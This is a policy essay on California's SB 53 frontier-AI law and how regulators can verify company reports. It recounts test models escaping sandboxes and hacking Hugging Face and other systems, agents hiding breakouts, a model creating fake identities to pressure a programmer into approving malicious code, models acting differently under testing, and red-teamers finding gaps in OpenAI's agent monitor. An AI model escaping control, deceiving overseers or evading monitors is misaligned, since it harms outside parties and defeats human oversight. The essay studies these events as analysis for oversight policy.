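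- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law leaves out some risks, such as those from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. It then defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Weights: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
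- Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only deception can qualify as a reportable incident before anyone is harmed. If a spy stole the weights of even the most dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft to Cal OES unless somebody was hurt. This limit was deliberate, since the California Assembly's analysis shows that legislators narrowed some categories to events that "actually result in harm". Requiring harm makes incidents easier to recognise and keeps the number of reports down, but it also means that officials hear of most incidents too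 late to prevent the damage.

### The Hugging Face hack

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and gained access to Hugging Face's systems. None of this triggered California's law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Pho reported that the state said the event fell below the reporting threshold, and the definition makes it fairly clear why.

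| Kind of incident | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorised access to another company's systems | Any reported death or injury; access to a frontier model's weights |
| Catastrophe | A cyberattack by models that had escaped control | Any report of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses |
| Loss of control | The models escaped their test environment | Any reported death or injury |
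| Deception | The models got past OpenAI's controls | Clear public evidence that they deceived OpenAI, and that this showed a higher catastrophic risk |

The hack was not exempt from reporting just because the models were unreleased. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a frontier model, so the law plainly covers some incidents inside companies. Each model would also have had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, which outsiders can't check.

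The law's catastrophe category covers "harm" from a catastrophic risk that comes true, which most naturally means that a catastrophe has happened. A lawyer could try to fit the hack under this category, because the law doesn't state how large the harm must be. The lawyer could argue that an escaped model capable of doing $1 billion of damage poses a catastrophic risk, so any harm it does should count. But a company deciding whether to report its own embarrassing incident will prefer the more natural reading.

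Deception is the closest fit under SB 53, but a model can break through a barrier without deceiving anyone. The case would be different if the models had falsified records or disguised what they were doing. Constantin adds that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the hack. Breakouts can continue that long because the agents hide them or because nobody is looking, and SB 53 covers only hiding. OpenAI holds the records that would show which happened, and under the law it also decides whether to report.

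The deadlines would not have helped, because both apply only to critical safety incidents. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and the law sets no limit on how long discovery can take. If agents had escaped in March and the company had noticed on 1 June, a report on 16 June would have been on time. Fifteen days is generous, because the first report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved, and the company can amend it later. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, and the EU's Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

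The 24-hour rule, by contrast, is meant to warn whichever authority can act on the danger, such as the police. The developer must give this warning only if a critical incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. An agent running out of control in a hospital's systems might pose that risk, but the incident would also have to qualify as critical.

### What the public learned afterwards

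The public learned of the hack because OpenAI announced it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, which showed that the problem was not limited to one company. Given the timing, OpenAI's announcement may have prompted the others, though they could already have been preparing their own. Each company chose what to reveal, and a company that kept quiet about a similar event would have looked safer than all three.

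OpenAI then asked California to widen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, in a request published on 21 August. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It suggested covering anything a model does that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

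That wording would be a substantial improvement because it would cover the Hugging Face hack without requiring death or injury. Because it includes the word "could", it might also cover a failed attempt. But it would not cover the agent at the waterworks in the Corbel example, which threatened the pumps rather than confidential information. Companies that ask for rules after an accident tend to base them on that accident, so legislators should test such a proposal on other cases. The public still learned from the request that the company with the most direct knowledge of the hack thought the state should have heard about such things.

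The public learned more about the law than about the hack from the argument over who was to blame for the gap. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho's outlet that Governor Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, and signing the narrower law. The state's answer showed that its threshold was high, but not how the models escaped or whether other companies were at risk.

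The attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI could reveal more, because a subpoena can compel a company to hand over records it would not volunteer, even when no reporting rule applies. But the records go to the attorney general's lawyers. The public learns that an investigation is under way, and will see the evidence only if the office publishes it or brings a case.

In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the dangers. Those quotations were already public, so the filing adds little new evidence. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs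 may be able to demand internal documents, as plaintiffs did in the tobacco litigation.

The state's first annual summary of incidents, due in 2027, covers only critical safety incidents, so it may not mention the hack. The main source of information about the hack, the most prominent AI incident of 2026, will then still be the company that caused it.

### Models at work inside the company

OpenAI was only testing its models, but companies also use unreleased models for work such as writing software or running experiments. Outsiders have few ways to notice if something goes wrong, because customers and journalists can't use these models. The evidence is in internal logs, which are read by the company's own employees.

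SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or test the model doesn't count. A company could therefore use thousands of copies of a model internally to write software for a year before it had to publish a report on it. After release, a substantial modification requires a new report, but the developer defines in its own framework how much change counts as substantial.

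The stage at which a model must be reported matters more as AI does more of the work of building AI. An unreleased model that writes faulty or sabotaged training code could pass the problem on to its successor, which millions of people might then use. Ziosi says the challenges California still has to meet include a possible future in which AI fully automates AI research, and making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

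Several proposals from 2026 would make internal use easier to see. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing a summary and giving the sensitive detail to regulators, but they leave open which figures the summary should include. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three: how much AI research and development the AI does, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also published a snapshot of its own figures.

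Figures on oversight would have been the most relevant to the Hugging Face hack. If a company disclosed that its monitors examined only a small share of what its agents did, officials could ask about the rest before an agent escaped. The share of research that AI does is harder to interpret, because an agent may write nearly all the code while people make nearly all the decisions. A company could report whichever of those figures suited it, so a rule would have to specify how to measure the share.

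*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In its example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable, 19% on serving customers and 4% on the classifiers that act as safeguards. Larsen and Dean mainly want governments to use the figures to enforce a cap and slow AI development, but people who don't want a cap could use them too. If the share for capability research rose from 40% to 64% in two quarters, an official would have good reason to ask what the company was building.

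Some work fits more than one category. An experiment that makes a model cheaper to run may help customers and also free computing power to train a stronger one. A company wanting to avoid attention could report the whole experiment as customer service. The public would also learn little about safety from the figures alone, since a company could spend heavily on safeguards that don't work.

A law could also require the first public notice before a model is released. SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they review risks before they decide to release a model "or use it extensively internally". A decision to use a new model extensively inside the company could trigger a short notice stating that this use has begun, what the model is allowed to do, and whether it crossed any risk threshold. Competitors would learn that a release might be near. If that seemed too harmful to the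 developer, the regulator could receive the notice at once and the public three months later, when the information would be much less useful to competitors.

### The cost of a wide trigger

If regulators responded to a case like Hugging Face by requiring a report whenever an AI agent does something it shouldn't, they would receive a great many reports, most of them about trivial mistakes. Suppose ten developers each run a million agent tasks a day, and in 1 task out of 100,000 the agent tries to open a file or system outside its assignment. Each developer would file 10 reports a day, for a total of 36,500 a year. If an official took an hour to read each one, the agency would need about 20 full-time staff just for reading. If only one report in a thousand mattered, they would have to find about 36 important ones a year among the rest.

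Under wide triggers, a developer with sensitive alarms may also look more dangerous than one with poor alarms, because it will notice more strange behaviour and file more reports. It could reduce the number of reports by making its alarms less sensitive, a result regulators should especially want to avoid. Officials therefore shouldn't rank companies by how many incidents they report, and journalists should be careful with such rankings too.

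A better trigger would depend on facts that a company can establish quickly. The rule could require a prompt report whenever a model gained access to an outside system without the owner's permission, someone stole a frontier model's weights, or a person had to step in to prevent death, injury or damage to essential services. The hack would have qualified as soon as OpenAI discovered it, and the near miss at the waterworks would have qualified too. A company would not have to report that an agent had opened the wrong file on the company's own network.

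There will still be borderline cases, and companies will usually decide them in their own favour. Ziosi treats how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California has yet to settle. One way to limit urgent reports is to let companies log lesser events and file the log with the regulator every three months, including a line on each event they considered reporting at once but didn't. OpenAI would then have had to tell the state about the hack by the autumn, even if its lawyers were sure it fell below the threshold. That would have been slower than OpenAI's own announcement, but the requirement would also cover companies that announce nothing.

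### Harm without an event

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm from "a single incident", which excludes slow harm, however large. Suppose a companion chatbot contributed to 200 suicides over two years, each in a different home. The total is four times the law's figure of 50, but no single incident reaches it, and the chatbot did not build a weapon, attack a computer or escape anyone's control. The developer would not have to file an incident report under this law. Adding more types of incident to the law would cover the deaths that somebody connected with the chatbot, but not a gradual rise in loneliness or a decline in children's writing, because these don't happen on a particular day.

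Periodic reports can pick up some of these changes because the calendar triggers them and nobody has to notice anything first. Suppose a developer asks a new random sample of 20,000 users every quarter whether they have gone a week without talking to a friend in person. It gets these results over a year:

| | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who say yes | 400 | 420 | 440 | 460 | 480 |
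| Share of sample | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.4% |

No quarter looks alarming on its own, because two samples of this size will often differ by 20 people through chance alone. An official who saw only the last two reports could reasonably ignore the difference. But chance would produce a gap as large as the 80 between the start and the end of the year less than 1% of the time. If the result held for ten million users, 40,000 more of them would be going a week without seeing a friend. The company would have to ask the same question in the same way each time, because a small change in wording could easily move the answer by more than 0.4 percentage points.

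SB 53 also requires reports on a schedule, but these are summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, which go to Cal OES. The law does not require developers to regularly count how many people use a model, how old they are, or how they are doing. A legislature could require a short list of such figures without changing the definition of an incident. Most of these figures would not reveal dangerous techniques, so developers could publish them, and a school could see whether use by 13-year-olds had doubled since it approved the product.

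Companies that file periodic reports learn to copy the last one. A regulator can make this harder by asking for numbers instead of assurances and by requiring a note on what has changed. It should also change the questions now and then, but keep a few fixed so that answers can be compared over time. Even a perfect series on users' loneliness would need a comparison group of non-users, since loneliness might have risen among everyone that year.

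## Checking what companies report and acting on it

A developer might report every quarter that only 2% of its users are lonely. The figure could be low because users are doing well, or because the company surveyed only people who had just given the chatbot five stars, and the filing would look the same either way. An official has four main ways to find out which is true, and the later ones generally require more access to the company.

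| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the filing | Contradictions, missing evidence, conclusions that don't follow | Anything the company left out |
| Questioning staff | Vague wording, disagreements inside the company | Mistakes that the staff share |
| Testing the model | False claims about what the model or its safeguards can do | How the company uses the model; a model that behaves differently in tests |
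| Examining internal records | Wrong figures, events nobody reported | Events nobody recorded, records nobody handed over |

A careful reader of the loneliness survey would notice that the company doesn't explain how it chose its sample. The analyst who ran the survey could explain this, and the list of invited users would show whether that explanation was accurate. Testing the chatbot would help least, because it would show how the chatbot answers a lonely person but not how many lonely people use it.

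Under SB 53, Cal OES can read companies' filings but has no right to carry out the other three checks. The best evidence on how well all four checks work comes from METR, a nonprofit evaluation group that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026 at the company's invitation.

### Reading the filing

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

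A good reader can find faults like these from the report alone. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", and a reader usually needs the individual answers to catch that kind of error. The criticism apparently had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed whether Anthropic's models might pursue harmful aims of their own. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the company's August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave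 less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

An official who read only that METR agreed the risk was low would miss the most important part, which is why METR agreed. If a model is safe because it isn't very capable, that reassurance stops applying as models improve.

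The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Just reading these examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A law can easily provide the same benefit by giving the unredacted document to whoever checks it, as the EU does with safety frameworks and Illinois plans to do with auditors.

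Even the fuller text contains only what the company put in it. Anthropic's August report disclosed some embarrassing things, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on it, Mowshowitz gives the company credit for these disclosures, on the presumption that it did not silently omit anything worse. Someone who reads only the filings has little way to check that presumption.

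Many of the claims are also hard to prove wrong. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A regulator can partly fix this by asking for numerical claims, such as how many of 100 deliberate sabotage attempts the company's monitors caught.

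### Asking the people who did the work

METR went further in a second project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

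The interviews gave explanations that test scores could not. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI help they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Brinsa (2026) recounts both answers in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* and reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI. A single written statement from the company could easily have hidden that disagreement.

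Sincere staff can also mislead an inspector. In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and itself estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

Both figures could be right. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 55 of them are work that AI makes 12 times faster. Those 55 days shrink to fewer than 5, but the other 45, perhaps spent waiting for training runs, stay the same. The project then takes about 50 days, which is only twice as fast. An official who asked employees about their own productivity and applied the answer to the whole company would overestimate the speedup by a factor of six.

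### Testing the model

In its earlier review of Opus 4.6, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the company's report. It agreed partly because its own tests showed that the model could not do research and development in key fields. So a reviewer's tests can support a company's conclusion when its report is unconvincing, as well as reveal problems that a convincing report hides.

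Outside testers sometimes find behaviour that nobody asked about. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, the model created fake identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Anthropic's account. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. But it needs companies to submit their models, and Ruberry reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest one.

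Testers can attack a company's safeguards too. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. A rule that requires a test should also require a second one to check the repairs, since otherwise the only evidence of them is the company's own statement.

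A model may recognise a test and behave better during it, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own assessment. Cotra adds that when companies report scores on alignment tests, outsiders struggle to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Testers also need access to the right models. In its autumn project, METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and relied on the company's records of their scores.

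### Going through the records

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what its models did.

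Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which the first search missed because it left out a set of transcripts. The company noticed the omission in August while collecting files to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

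The July count missed a fourth incident that staff didn't know about, so the error did not require anyone to lie. Questioning staff would not have revealed the incident, and testing a current model would not have shown what an early version of Opus 4.6 did in January. METR did not find it either. The company found it because someone outside wanted to see the files. Inspection can lead a company to discover incidents it had missed, a benefit that is easy to overlook.

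An inspector still has reason to check the larger search, since Anthropic ran it and used its own model to do most of the reading. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would show very little. If the inspector read 3,000 and found no incidents, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 1,000, which could still mean up to about 470,000 incidents among 470 million transcripts. A better check would be to plant 100 fake incidents in the files and see how many the search finds.

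Regulators can also use records to check a company's explanation of an event. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected to the letter, and Anthropic later walked it back. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that chief executive Dario Amodei agreed the company could have handled it better. Legislators who had only the letter could not judge whether it was fair. The transcripts might show whether a model kept going after it had reason to think the systems were real.

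### 1.97 and "not yet by a factor of 2"

In the published version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

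METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. The public August report put the acceleration at "less than two", which a reader might have taken to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The report therefore understated the acceleration, though its wording may have been literally true, and only a reader with both versions could have noticed.

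METR's own figures are also very uncertain. In its main analysis, which uses an index combining scores from many tests, METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. After weighing these results with evidence the public can't see, most of the team settled on about 2, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

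If the threshold for a duty is research going twice as fast, a company with an estimate of 1.97 can say that the duty doesn't apply, and nobody can prove otherwise. It would be better for the duty to begin when the company can no longer show that the rate is below two. Anthropic could not have shown that, because its interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

### Who decided what METR saw

METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for information and remove non-public details from what METR published.

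| Review | What METR used | What Anthropic could remove, and did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact the review; removed nothing |
| November 2026, AI research | Private risk report, internal data, about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers where the redactions mattered. Disclosing redactions is better than hiding them, but readers still have to trust METR on how the redacted evidence supports its conclusions. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google,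 Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from what it notes, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also ended a planned check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, the split that Larsen and Dean want an auditor to verify. METR could tell the public that Anthropic had ended the check, but it had no power to do anything else.

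Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. During the autumn project, one member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

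Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the project, though it used Anthropic's models for free. Its October and November findings, published after Gyges wrote, are awkward enough for Anthropic to suggest that METR is not simply a friendly reviewer.

The complaint about authority is much harder to answer. Amodei compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, but a bank can't tell its supervisor to stop looking at something. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also acknowledged in 2025 that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Voluntary access therefore works best with companies willing to cooperate, but a law also has to deal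 with companies that aren't.

### Auditors and who pays them

California has recently passed two laws that should make outside checks more common. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The Governor has ordered state agencies to fast-track both.

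These laws mainly help to supply competent auditors. They do less to make frontier developers hire one. The state's November recommendations would add that duty. A registry would at least let a hospital check whether the auditor that approved a product meets the state's standards. It would be more useful if it also listed each auditor's clients and fees.

An auditor that the company selects and pays has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may not be hired again. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard,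 and the factories assigned to them went on to pollute less.

A state could copy most of this for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, and the state would assign an auditor from the registry. The hard part would be rechecking the auditor's work. A second inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but two competent, honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is misaligned.

### Penalties and an alleged breach

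California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish or file a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own published framework. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.01% of revenue. The EU's limit is 3% of revenue, which would be $300 million for the same company.

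SB 53 also excuses a company's false statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes like the missed fourth incident. It would also make a claim like "not yet by a factor of 2" very hard to punish, since a company could defend it as a fair reading of uncertain figures.

The first prominent allegation under the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company rated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to the group, the framework required a model with that rating to have safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own over long periods. It did not think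 this model could, and said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

Anyone could make this allegation, because the framework was public. But no one could settle it just by reading the framework, since the answer depended on what OpenAI had meant by its wording and on what the model could do. To settle it, an official would have to examine how the company had applied the rule internally and test the model for long-range autonomy.

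Punishing companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Calvin accused Anthropic of writing a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and said the framework contains nothing binding about internal use. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Both can be right, because a company that expects to make frequent changes to its safety policy won't want to risk a fine over every sentence in it. The public then gets an enforceable document that doesn't contain much.

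### Employees who come forward

Employees can report a problem that no inspector thought to ask about. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or their managers that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

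Critics argue, with some justification, that this protection is too narrow. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but not contractors or an engineer on another team who happens to see the logs. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer for reporting a crime or a false filing, so the gap mostly concerns conduct that is dangerous but legal.

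That gap in protection is wide for long-term effects. An employee who finds that a companion chatbot is making teenagers lonelier has not found a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and the company may not have broken any law. A legislature could protect anyone working for a developer, including contractors, who reports any serious danger to the public. Employees would still be protected mainly when reporting to officials and managers, so the public would hear of the danger only if an official or manager acted or published something.

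### Enough people to read it all

METR's autumn project took two and a half people about 11 weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. It addressed one main question at one cooperating company. To get answers of that quality to four questions a year from each of five developers, a regulator would need about ten full-time specialists, plus lawyers to deal with developers that refused to cooperate.

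Ten specialists is a small number for a government to hire, but AI companies want to hire the same people. Cal OES mostly deals with emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes, but at least one person with the right background, a contributor to the Carnegie report, now works there. Two others who worked on or advised that report have joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

Regulators can use outside experts. METR, for example, provides technical assistance to the European AI Office and belongs to California's cybersecurity task force. This makes sense while experts are scarce, but a regulator that relies on METR to interpret a filing will not have a fully independent view of METR's own reviews. The regulator needs at least a few staff who can tell when an outside expert is wrong.

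Legislators could learn a lot by asking a regulator how many filings it received, how many a specialist read, and how many led the regulator to question the company. None of these numbers would expose a trade secret. If an agency received 40 filings and asked no questions, the public would have good reason to doubt that anyone had read them properly.

### What officials can do with a worrying report

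Suppose Corbel sells its model Corbel 4 in California and Europe, and reports that the model deceived the company's engineers to avoid monitoring, in a way that shows a higher catastrophic risk. Officials in Sacramento and Brussels both believe the report.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Get more evidence | Cal OES can ask; the Attorney General can subpoena records in an investigation | AI Office can demand documents and answers |
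| Test the model | Only if Corbel agrees | AI Office can evaluate it or appoint independent experts |
| Make Corbel reduce the risk | No direct power under SB 53 | European Commission can require it after an evaluation raises serious concern |
| Take the model off the market | No direct power under SB 53 | European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

Cal OES can pass the report to other parts of government, which might persuade Corbel to act. The Attorney General can sue if Corbel broke the law, but selling a dangerous model does not in itself violate SB 53. If Corbel filed its report on time and followed its own framework, it has complied and can keep selling the model, even if state officials are worried about it.

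European officials can do much more, but only in steps. They would normally ask for documents and talk to the company before testing the model, and they can order a recall only if they have a serious and well-supported concern. These powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence of how quickly the European Commission can use them. A procedure that takes months would do little to stop a model that is already breaking into other computers.

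### Evidence first, or binding rules now

The Carnegie report defends California's approach as a way to learn before regulating more heavily. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as "trust but verify". Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while it gains ways to verify their claims. The Carnegie report argues that this shouldn't be the last step and that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models.

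METR's reviews give this argument some support but also show its main weakness. Outsiders learned things that would improve a future rule, such as how an acceleration threshold can fail, but they learned them because Anthropic chose to give them access. SB 53 still relies heavily on trust and so far provides little power to verify what companies report.

On 18 November 2026, eight days after the Carnegie report came out, the Governor of California published recommendations that go much further. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them with advice from four outside experts and from Cal OES. They propose that:

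- the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards for all AI developers
- independent organisations test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment
- companies report more kinds of incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models
- the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

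The governor's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. The best known is the Hugging Face hack. Most of the recommendations would need new legislation.

The best argument against binding standards is that nobody yet knows what they should contain. Cotra says the science of loss-of-control risk is at an early stage, with no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. She worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing." If California required every model to pass a particular alignment test in 2027, developers would train for the test, and a pass might mean little by 2028.

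That argument is much stronger against some of the five proposals than others. It is strong against detailed standards and a cap on self-improvement, since METR and Anthropic could not say with any confidence whether research was going 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It is weak against mandatory outside access, because inspectors would collect the evidence officials lack. People who want to learn first therefore have the most reason to support this proposal. Mandatory access would have let METR finish the check on computing power.

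The argument is also fairly weak against a power to shut models down. Officials don't need a theory of alignment to see that a model is attacking a hospital. They must also know who would lose the service, because another hospital may depend on the same model to read its scans. A shutdown also can't reach copies of the model that people have already downloaded. A law could limit the first order to a few days and require a judge to approve anything longer. The company should also have to rehearse a shutdown before an emergency happens.

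Federal law might override whatever California does. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that later leaked would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Calvin objected that it seemed to stop states from blocking dangerous deployments and to make it very hard for the federal government to block them. Mowshowitz did not think the draft was clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

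If California gets a shutdown power, the public will notice when the state uses it, because a popular chatbot will stop working. People will immediately want to know why, but the reason may be in a filing that the state has promised to keep confidential.

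## Protecting secrets and publishing what regulators hold

If California shut down Corbel 4, officials could quickly tell people which model they had stopped and what kind of danger they feared. They would have good reason to withhold other parts of Corbel's report. An account of how the model deceived its engineers might help someone train another model to do the same, and the logs might contain customers' private messages. It is less clear whether officials should publish most of what the public would want to know, such as the results of Corbel's tests and how long the company had known about them.

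### Four reasons for secrecy

Companies and governments mostly justify secrecy about AI by citing security, public safety, privacy or trade secrets. Each is sometimes a good reason, but they stop applying at different times.

Security is a strong reason for secrecy until a weakness is fixed. If Corbel finds that a certain phrase switches off its filters, publishing the phrase before the repair mostly helps attackers. After the repair, secrecy protects little, and publishing the phrase lets other developers check their own models for the same flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

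Public safety can justify keeping information secret for much longer, because nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen the way they can patch software. This justifies withholding the method for making the pathogen, but rarely the fact that a model can help make it. The developer needs at most a short delay to improve its filters before that fact becomes public.

Privacy is a reason to withhold information about people who never agreed to appear in a filing, such as users whose chats ended up in the evidence. This reason doesn't lapse with time, because a message about someone's illness is still private ten years later. It is also the easiest reason to satisfy while still publishing something, since a figure for 20,000 users doesn't identify anyone. But information about small groups can identify people. For example, a report of an injury to a 15-year-old user in a county of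 1,200 people would identify the child.

Trade secrets mainly benefit the companies that hold them, but the public also has a reason to protect them. A developer has less reason to spend a year finding a cheaper way to train models if rivals can read about it as soon as it works, and rivals abroad may not have to publish anything in return. Safety methods are a harder case. If Corbel invents a better test for deception and a competitor copies it, the competitor's customers are safer, but Corbel paid for the work and might not pay for the next test. A law could require Corbel to disclose the result and enough description to judge the test, while letting it keep the test software secret.

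Embarrassment is not a legitimate reason, but a company can often describe an embarrassing fact as a trade secret.

### Redaction and public records

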